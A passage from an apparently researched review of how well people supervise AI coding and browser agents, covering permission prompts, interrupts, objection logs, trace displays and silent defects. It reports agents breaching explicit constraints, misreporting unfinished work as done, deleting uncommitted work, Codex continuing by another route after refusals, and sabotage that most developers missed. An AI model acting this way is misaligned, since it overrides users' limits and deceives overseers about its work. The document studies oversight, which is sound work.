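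Showing people fewer, more suspicious prompts didn't help either. The model picked out every case of overreach, but participants still approved 46% of them. GitHub Copilot's newer mode sorts requests in a similar way, and it works only if the operator refuses the bad ones.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the approval rate from 40% to 32% in the group that judged everything individually. Other approvals are harder to defend. Participants in the rules group saw 56 prompts for overreach that they had said beforehand the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them.

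The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk, so developers might judge commands on their own machines differently. But participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, even though one group had blocked much less than the others. An operator's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that their approvals are protecting them.

All these experiments count a refusal as a catch, but an agent in real use may try another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped requesting approval and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with their refusals.

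## What developers catch in everyday use

The evidence on everyday use comes from developers' accounts of how they supervise agents and from logs of what they did when they were unhappy with the result. In the experiments on permission prompts, the researchers knew which commands were dangerous, but in everyday work nobody plants deviations or keeps a list of the ones that occurred.

### How many operators watch

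In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, run in August and September 2026, 57% said they watch agent output and intervene when needed. But in interviews with 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that the developers rarely monitored an agent in real time. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and the few who looked at the log skimmed it. The developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent started doing things nobody had asked for.

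Both findings can be true, because a developer who glances at the terminal twice an hour can truthfully say in a survey that they watch and intervene when needed. The interviewer asked people to describe what they do before, during and after a run, and the same developer would probably have described those glances. People may also overstate their diligence in a survey, even an anonymous one.

The samples differ too. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers, while about a third of the survey's respondents answered as freelancers or independent developers, who may work differently. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, a year before the survey. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that task size explains much of what they found. Their interviewees split work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly, so checking the result was easier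 than following the run.

In the observational study *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 19 experienced developers spent about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects while sharing their screens and thinking aloud. They distinguished monitoring the agent from waiting for it, and could switch between the two within a single run. "Sometimes I read them and sometimes I don't," one said of the agent's messages. Another did other work or watched YouTube while waiting. Developers like these could truthfully tick the survey's box and also tell an interviewer that they seldom monitor the agent.

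These sessions probably exaggerate how much people watch, since a researcher was on the call asking them to talk about their work. Park and colleagues also tagged passages about supervision in 30 Reddit threads and found 366 about reviewing finished work, 73 about monitoring and 74 about waiting. People may simply find review more interesting to discuss, but the Microsoft interviewees also talked about it more than any other form of oversight. The typical operator seems to look at the live output now and then and do most of the checking after the agent finishes.

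### Interrupts and pushback

Logs record when an operator objected, but not whether they were looking at the screen. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. At about 13 prompts per session, that is roughly six interrupts per ten sessions and six pushbacks per session.

Operators therefore object about ten times as often after a turn as during it. This is unsurprising because the median turn lasts only 20 seconds, but it means most objections come too late to prevent anything the agent did to a database or a live server.

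Many interrupts aren't responses to a deviation. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one that presents a finished plan, although this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users had read the plan and decided to redirect the agent before it changed any code. That is useful oversight, but it is closer to declining an approval prompt than to catching a deviation in live output.

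Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy gives reasons for interrupts, based on Claude's classification of 500,000 of them:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interrupts |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
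| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

If the same mix holds in SWE-chat, users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 1.4% of turns (32% of 4.5%). And in some of those turns, the user will have left something out of the request.

The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that developers step in less often because of danger than because of ordinary mistakes. They most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Such commands are rarer, so the lower figure doesn't mean that developers ignore them. But operators practise steering the agent every day, and that skill may not carry over to spotting the one command that deletes a database.

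Baumann and colleagues found no sign that operators object less when they leave all the coding to the agent. In the 41% of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users pushed back at about the same rate as in other sessions. Interrupt rates varied only between 3.5% and 5.2% depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

These users evidently check the agent's work, though perhaps not by reading the code. They pushed back most often, at a rate of 74%, in two groups of tasks. One was work on visual interfaces, where mistakes such as a misplaced button are easy to see. Security flaws aren't visible in this way, and security findings were most frequent in code that agents wrote almost alone. Users can therefore push back often and still miss many errors.

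In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's own data, however, Claude asked more often than users interrupted, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues note the discrepancy but don't explain it.

### Experienced users interrupt more

The same Anthropic study tracked how supervision varies with experience among people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approve. At 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interrupts also rose, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among the most experienced.

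Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have better instincts for when to step in. If so, operators who give up permission prompts are still watching, perhaps more effectively. The Decoder was more skeptical, pointing out in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that even experienced users let over 90% of steps pass without intervening. Most steps presumably need no intervention, so that figure alone isn't evidence of neglect.

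Some of the rise should follow from the change in settings alone. An operator with prompts can stop the agent by refusing a command, and an operator without them has to interrupt. To see how much this could explain, suppose that users interrupt a share *x* of turns in auto-approve sessions and *y* in all others, whatever their experience. Treating shares of sessions as shares of turns, the two groups give

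0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 5%

0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 9%

which has the solution *x* = 21% and *y* = 1%. The change in settings would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted a fifth of all turns when auto-approving and almost none otherwise. A fifth seems far too high, given that SWE-chat's early adopters interrupted 4.5% of turns overall. Something else must have changed too.

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in a footnote, and it found more interrupts on more complex tasks. Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user seemed to know the subject of the task. A prompt set off about 5 actions in novice sessions and about 12 in expert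 sessions. If new and experienced users resemble these novices and experts, interrupts fell with experience from 1 per 100 actions (5% of turns ÷ 5) to 0.75 (9% ÷ 12).

That comparison probably overcorrects. Someone with 750 sessions can still be a novice at a given task. Among sessions of a similar kind and value, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions, or 41% in total (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41). At that rate of increase, interrupts per 100 actions would have risen from 1 to about 1.3. Longer turns could explain anywhere from about half of the rise to all of it.

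The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic published the curves on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that intensively might have interrupted often in their first week too. The curves compare accounts at different levels of experience, so they don't establish that individual users changed.

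Other figures in the study suggest the opposite. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex ones. Both API figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

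The study is decent evidence that many people who auto-approve still pay some attention, but it does little to show that they catch a larger share of deviations than beginners do. They would also interrupt more if the agent deviated more often on their harder tasks.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August, so new users no longer start with a prompt for every command. This change is a natural test of why people interrupt the agent. If they interrupt because the prompts are gone, today's beginners should interrupt more than the beginners of 2025 did. If interrupting takes experience, today's beginners should interrupt about as rarely as those in 2025, but without the prompts that gave earlier beginners another chance to catch problems.

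### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of developers' objections. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. About 72% of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory, and the rest came from the first release of SWE-chat. The language model GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

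An episode can take more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor sessions | Terminal sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
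| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Breaches of constraints range from petty to serious. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and others made unauthorised changes to cloud infrastructure that put users' data at risk. Breaches may top the table partly because they are easy to recognise. Tang and colleagues warn that developers tend to complain about breached constraints and overreach, but often fix small coding errors in the editor without mentioning them. The table therefore ranks what developers complain about, which may differ from what agents most often get wrong.

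When an agent misreported its work, the developer often found out by trying the result. The agent would declare a feature finished, and the developer would reply that it still didn't work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often encountered agents that claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but a growing share of them involved breached constraints or misreporting. Tang and colleagues suggest that model developers can easily reward working code during training, while it is harder to measure whether a model obeys a user's constraints and reports honestly.

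In terminal sessions, they found about 0.05 episodes per user message, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted pushback after 46% of turns. The datasets only partly overlap, but they are hardly different enough to explain a ninefold gap. Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if it supplies missing information or redirects the approach, and a developer may push back several times about one problem. Probably only a small part of pushback responds to a clear deviation, and the rest is ordinary steering.

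### How much damage the episodes did

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the agent finalised a release without confirmation. In another, it rewrote the project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. Five of these 11 episodes affected systems outside the project.

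The figure of 11 is uncertain. When Tang and colleagues tested the model's labels on 100 episodes, its severity ratings matched the experts' final ratings only 64% of the time, and the experts had initially agreed with each other on 71%. Even a few errors per thousand episodes would greatly distort a count this small. Serious damage looks rare among the episodes, but the data are too imprecise to distinguish a rate of one in 1,500 from one in 500.

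Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low damage as proof that agents are safe. They argue that developers deal with problems before the damage spreads. This is plausible for some episodes, such as a wrong fix that the developer rejects before release. But the study has no comparison group in which nobody objected, so it can't show how much damage the objections prevented. Many deviations would have been harmless anyway. For example, one agent took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling rather than separate pages, which would not have destroyed anything.

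The logs show a resolution for only 9.3% of episodes (1,504), because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a fix. In 91.5% of those resolved episodes, the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

When a developer had to object, the agent had rarely solved the problem unprompted, but the 3% self-correction rate doesn't measure how often agents notice their own errors. An episode enters the dataset only if the developer objected, so the study leaves out every mistake that an agent fixed before anyone complained. Self-correction was more common, at 20%, for malformed commands, which produce an immediate error message.

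### Starting over

Telling a running agent that it has gone wrong doesn't always work. Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said correcting an agent mid-run was inefficient and unreliable. One found that even with the right context "it doesn't get back on track", so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Two people are limited evidence for a general claim, and agents have improved since mid-2025. But in the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers still often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

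The developers whom Park and colleagues observed sometimes sent an extra message while the agent kept working, but when they saw a fundamental problem, they stopped the run and returned to planning. One Reddit user in the same study said piecemeal correction can fail because, over a series of fixes, the agent starts building on its own earlier assumptions. A new session removes those assumptions, along with any useful context the agent had gathered, but doesn't undo changes already made to files.

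An operator who expects to lose twenty minutes of work by stopping and restarting the agent also has a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. In signal detection terms, a false alarm wastes more work, so the operator's criterion for objecting should become stricter.

Problems may recur in a new session. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 52% chance of containing an episode if the previous session in the same repository had at least one, compared with 34% if it had none. The difference could come from difficult projects or from developers who complain readily, so it doesn't show that restarting is useless. Malformed commands were especially likely to recur, and a new session won't fix a wrong path in the project's settings.

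### Terminals and editors

Developers who used an agent inside a code editor objected more often than those who used one in a terminal, at 0.13 episodes per message compared with 0.05. It is unclear from the logs whether editor users encountered more errors, noticed more of them, or both. They may have noticed more because an editor can display changed lines in place and people tend to use it for closer, step-by-step collaboration.

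The damage differed as well. Among episodes that did any, these were the parts affected:

| What the damage affected | Editor sessions | Terminal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Code or the task itself | 83.7% | 58.9% |
| The project, such as a commit to the wrong branch | 12.7% | 31.0% |
| The environment or its configuration | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Systems outside the project | 1.6% | 7.8% |

Damage in terminal sessions more often reached places where review after the turn may come too late. This makes sense because terminal agents more often deploy software, manage branches and call outside services. It is also a concern for live watching, since terminal users voiced fewer objections per message.

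The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, and most of the terminal sessions are more recent. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within the SpecStory data alone and found a weaker version of the same pattern, with breached constraints in 44.8% of terminal episodes and 32.3% of editor episodes. The choice of logging tool therefore can't explain the whole difference, but this doesn't show that moving the same developer and agent from an editor to a terminal would change anything.

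### Why these logs can't give a miss rate

A hit rate is the share of deviations that operators catch, so it can't be calculated from logs of objections, which record only the catches. The 16,118 episodes in Tang and colleagues' dataset would represent about 90% of all deviations if developers missed another 1,800 in the sessions studied, but only about 10% if they missed 145,000.

The study's filtering step shows how hard it is to count the deviations that developers miss. GPT-5.4 originally extracted 29,896 episodes, and the second pass rejected 13,778 of them. In some of these, the model had flagged behaviour it considered wrong although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Removing them was correct for a study of objections, but they would be the obvious place to start a study of misses. Many would reflect only the model's own preferences, so someone who knew the project would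 have to identify the real deviations.

The damage figures have the same limitation. The 90.5% of episodes that caused only extra effort or lost trust are a share of the deviations that developers noticed and complained about. Developers are more likely to complain about visible damage, so these deviations could be worse than average. But a leaked credential or an insecure function may cause damage long after the session, and no one may trace it back. These logs are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

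Some sessions are missing because SWE-chat receives a session's log only if the developer commits work from it, as Baumann and colleagues explain. If an operator sees an agent wreck a task, stops it and discards all its work, this successful catch may never reach the dataset. Sessions that operators abandon as hopeless may be missing too. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions had ended this way and deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 66 out of 100. The effect on interrupt rates is unknown.

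An objection in a log also doesn't mean that the operator caught the deviation in time. The log records when the operator typed a message, which may be long after the deviation began and after the harm window closed. In the invoice session, an operator who found the sample customers missing the next morning and complained in the same conversation would add one episode to a dataset like this, while an operator who stopped the agent, restored the database from a private backup and abandoned the session might add none.

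## Following an agent's steps and stepping in

Researchers can count the errors that people miss in controlled studies, but not in logs of everyday work. However, most of these studies use agents that click and type in a web browser or on a desktop as a person would.

A browser agent should be easier to follow than one in a terminal. Its screen shows the page after each step, so a supervisor can compare what the agent reports with the result. In early sessions for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), an agent working on a travel task listed its action as clicking on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. In the invoice session, the terminal printed "done" after the reset but didn't show that customers had been deleted. Browser agents are also slow. Zhou and colleagues allowed 10 to 20 seconds per step in their simulation, whereas the reset took less than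 two. Most people can also tell whether a shopping cart is right, while judging a shell command takes expertise. However, a developer usually knows their own project far better than a participant knows an assigned shopping task.

### Fewer problems or better catches

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person took part. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stepping in as strongly once such an action was visible.

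These are separate ways to reduce harm, since

uncorrected problems = problems that occur × share that people fail to correct

Suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 tasks and people correct half of them, leaving 20. If a plan reduces the 40 to 20 and people still correct half, 10 remain. People are no better at catching problems, but anyone who counted only the uncorrected ones might conclude that planning had made them better supervisors.

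The effectiveness of live watching depends on the share of deviations that people correct, which the choice of strategy affected less reliably. Participants' accounts suggest this is because intervening depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether a risky moment became "legible as requiring judgment" while the agent was running. Someone who sees a risky action but mistakes it for a routine step is unlikely to use a stop button.

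### Supervising on a split screen

Many of the same researchers had earlier tested people and agents on manipulative websites in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the study of developers' objections. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each contained one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates the user, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight.

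Participants didn't know the study was about dark patterns. When supervising, they watched a recording on a split screen, with the agent's plan as text on one side and its actions on the other. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Supervision did better on ten tasks, worse on two and the same on four. (Tang and colleagues write that it helped in 14 of 16, which counts the ties.)

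The agent probably deserves much of the credit. In tests without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself, and on the other five it stopped to ask the user. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, only those five tested whether a person would prevent harm:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked consent box | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45% | 82% |
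| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

On these five, the average rises from 33% to 54%. Supervisors still went along with the dark pattern almost half the time, even though the agent had paused for them. The percentages in individual rows are imprecise because each comes from only about 11 people.

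Supervisors often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from dark patterns they hadn't identified. They may just have been more willing to object to anything, which the experiment can't rule out because it included no harmless sites on which to count false alarms.

People supervising the agent also concentrated on the path it had chosen and took in less of the page around it, an effect Tang and colleagues call *attentional tunnelling*. One participant said of the products on a page, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Two others looked only at the tab the agent had opened. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

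A gap of seven percentage points is small and could have other causes. Someone watching a recording can't scroll down to see the rest of a page, and the agent may have passed some dark patterns too quickly for anyone to notice. The evidence for tunnelling therefore comes mainly from interviews with participants, though their accounts are specific and plausible.

The split screen also divided participants' attention. Eight described switching between the plan and the page, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which left them less attention for checking the website.

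A terminal shows the agent's prose and tool calls in a single panel, so the supervisor has to divide attention between them, much as between two panels. Tunnelling could be worse in a terminal because it shows only the files and commands that the agent chose, whereas a browser supervisor can look away from the agent's click to the rest of the page. In the invoice session, nothing about the database appeared on the screen until the agent reset it.

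### Three studies of traces

An agent's trace is the steps, explanations and screenshots it displays. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a browser and lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions.

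In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once on the live agent. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 attempts at it failed. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

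The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser held two.

The second study replaced live supervision with review of finished runs. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answer was correct using three kinds of summary that the researchers had made by hand:

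| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. But participants' explanations are consistent with the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not whether the agent read the right line.

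For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published averages:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
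| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was recognised | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They found the same number of errors as before, on average 41 seconds sooner. The interval around this time difference includes zero, so with 12 people it could be due to chance.

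The change in confidence is more worrying. People using the ordinary trace were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases, so they could no longer treat low confidence as a sign that they should look again.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the checklist's green ticks. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met it, even if the report was false. Participants were partly reading the agent's assessment of its own work in a clearer layout, so they had the same problem as an operator who relies on a self-report.

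People had a hit rate of 54% with both displays, under conditions that favored them. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, nothing was happening while they read, and they could search the web. Many redid the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use. But the tasks were hard, because the researchers preferred questions that couldn't be answered from a single screenshot.

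### Seeing a step and judging it

In most of these misses, the evidence was on the screen or a click away. But the person also had to recognize that the step called for a decision, and several things made that harder.

People sometimes miss an error because they expect the agent to correct it. In the early sessions by Zhou and colleagues, eight people each checked an agent on five tasks, and they failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. Three of those five trials involved the cooking game Overcooked. The participants saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked where it began, because the agent kept acting and they assumed it would correct itself. That assumption is sensible for a coding agent, which often breaks a test and then repairs it. But because agents do this often, a strange step is weak evidence of a deviation, and waiting to see what happens next uses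 up the harm window.

In the other two trials, it was unclear what counted as an error. The agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some travellers would have preferred. Operators face the same difficulty with overreach, when the agent does extra work that they might have wanted.

People may also notice a problem and decide not to pursue it. One of Magentic-UI's users saw that the agent wasn't on the official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and trusted the result anyway.

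Concentrating on the task can crowd out suspicion altogether. For Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, 303 people worked with chat-style agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent ranked job applicants according to a hidden note in a CV, for example, and another recommended a malicious Python package. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual:

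| Warning that participants received | Noticed something, or unsure |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted suspicious output | 25.0% |

Three-quarters of people later said they had noticed nothing unusual, even when an alert had stopped their work at the suspicious moment. Li and colleagues give inconsistent group sizes (roughly 100 each in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the differences between warnings are uncertain. Some of the attacks also left little for a user to see. The study is weaker evidence about which warning works best than about how seldom people become suspicious of an agent on their own.

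Technical knowledge gave no obvious protection. In the malicious package task, none of the IT professionals noticed anything wrong, while 8.1% of the other participants did. The researchers think the experts judged the quality of the suggestion and trusted the process behind it. This was a small difference on only one task, but a developer could easily make the same mistake with a command that looks sound.

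Some failures are obvious enough to restore a person's attention. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said failures could "snap" them back into checking, which doesn't happen when the output appears to work.

All of these experiments probably overstate how often people would recognise a deviation in ordinary use, where serious deviations are much rarer and therefore easier to miss. Half of the answers in the third trace study were wrong, and every site in the dark-pattern study contained a trap.

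### Deciding when to look

If supervisors can't watch everything, they have to choose when to check. Six of the eight people in the early sessions by Zhou and colleagues said that being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to look.

Errors tend to begin early in a run. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils everything after it, then

P(first error at step *m*) = *p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*)

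In the shopping task that Zhou and colleagues simulated, there were eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance (*p*) of being correct. The first error falls in the first four steps in 41% of runs and in the last four in 24%, while 34% of runs have no error. Later steps are just as error-prone, but many runs already contain an error by then. This is a fair model of an agent that builds on its own mistakes, but a poor model of a deviation such as the database reset, which can happen at any point in otherwise good work.

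Zhou and colleagues used this model to choose checkpoints at which a simulated desktop agent would stop and wait for the user. In their main experiment, 48 people each completed seven trials, some with these checkpoints and others with a single check at the end. Six of the seven trials contained an error that the participant had to find and have the agent repair.

Checkpoints reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time than a check at the end, because people had only the latest steps to consider.

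The experiment measured efficiency, so it doesn't show that checkpoints help people find errors they would otherwise miss. The agent also waited while people read, but an operator watching a terminal has to find the bad step while the agent keeps taking new steps.

### The missing measurement

No experiment appears to have measured detection latency, the time operators take to notice a deviation, in a live terminal stream. Detection latency is the most important measure for live watching, and coding agents are most often autonomous in terminals.

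*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) studied a similar setting, in which 16 developers supervised several coding agents at once, with and without a dashboard that showed each agent's progress and which ones needed attention. With the dashboard, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or rate themselves more successful at redirecting the agents. These results don't show how many deviations the developers caught. The paper also cites an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

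Measurements put coding agents' writing speed at 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. An average adult reads about 5.3 tokens per second, so an operator would need six to nine minutes to read one minute of continuous output and could not keep up by reading everything.

In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to record 53 people reading short Java programs that were either complete from the start or appeared gradually. When the code appeared gradually, people's eyes rested on fewer places for longer. However, to make this code readable, the researchers slowed it to between three and five tokens per second, when current models were producing about 99. Participants also had to understand the programs, not find faults in them, so the experiment doesn't show whether people catch more errors when code appears gradually.

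Accurately measuring how long operators take to notice a deviation is difficult because noticing doesn't show on the screen. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers using GitHub Copilot, warns that an open window, a moving cursor and scrolling don't prove attention. A developer may read without touching anything, or leave the output open while looking elsewhere. An interrupt shows that the operator had noticed something by then, but an operator who notices a deviation and lets it pass leaves no trace.

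Researchers could measure how quickly operators notice a deviation by planting one at a known time, tracking the operator's gaze and asking for a keypress at the first suspicion. That request would make operators more alert, so the measured times would probably be too short. The 230 to 271 seconds from the third trace study can't be used instead, because people spent that time reviewing a whole finished run and answering a hard question about it. Recognising one bad shell command should be much faster, but whether it typically takes two seconds or twenty is still a guess.

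## Errors that look like success

Operators who are checking the agent's work can still miss a *silent defect*, an error that passes the checks they can see. If the agent in the invoice session had also rounded some totals wrongly in a case that none of the 14 tests covers, the screen would still have shown "14 passed".

### Six tasks, two silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a controlled experiment on silent defects. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. For each person, the agent's initial code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in the other two.

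Participants had to get each function through automated checks before handing it over. Code with silent defects passed these checks, while code with visible failures didn't and had a comment explaining what was wrong. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants knew that passing didn't prove the code correct. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

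Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39% (one result is missing). The rate depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that only touch, such as 9–10 and 10–11 | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Lists a person in only one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
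| Report each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading in the file | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Merge tags regardless of capitals | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

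The researchers could have got an average near 10% or 75% by choosing different defects, so 39% isn't a general catch rate. The confidence ratings are more informative because they hardly varied. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the function met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught one.

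Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes correcting the defect and testing the correction, so the difference is not evidence that slower checking works better. The refund defect, which people caught most often, was in the task that took the least time.

More skilled programmers resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so people who delegate to agents every day may be no better at catching silent defects than people who rarely do.

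### A refund that goes missing

The billing task shows how a sensible check can miss a defect. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored both. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
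| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The second test is reasonable, since the requirements mention cancellations, but only the third can expose the defect. The person running it also has to realise that $50 is the wrong answer. A careful reader could find the error in the code without running anything.

The researchers traced how far the checking got in all 71 cases. In the 43 misses, it broke down at these points:

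| Where the checking broke down | Misses |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Extra checks tested a plausible but different risk | 5 |
| A check exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

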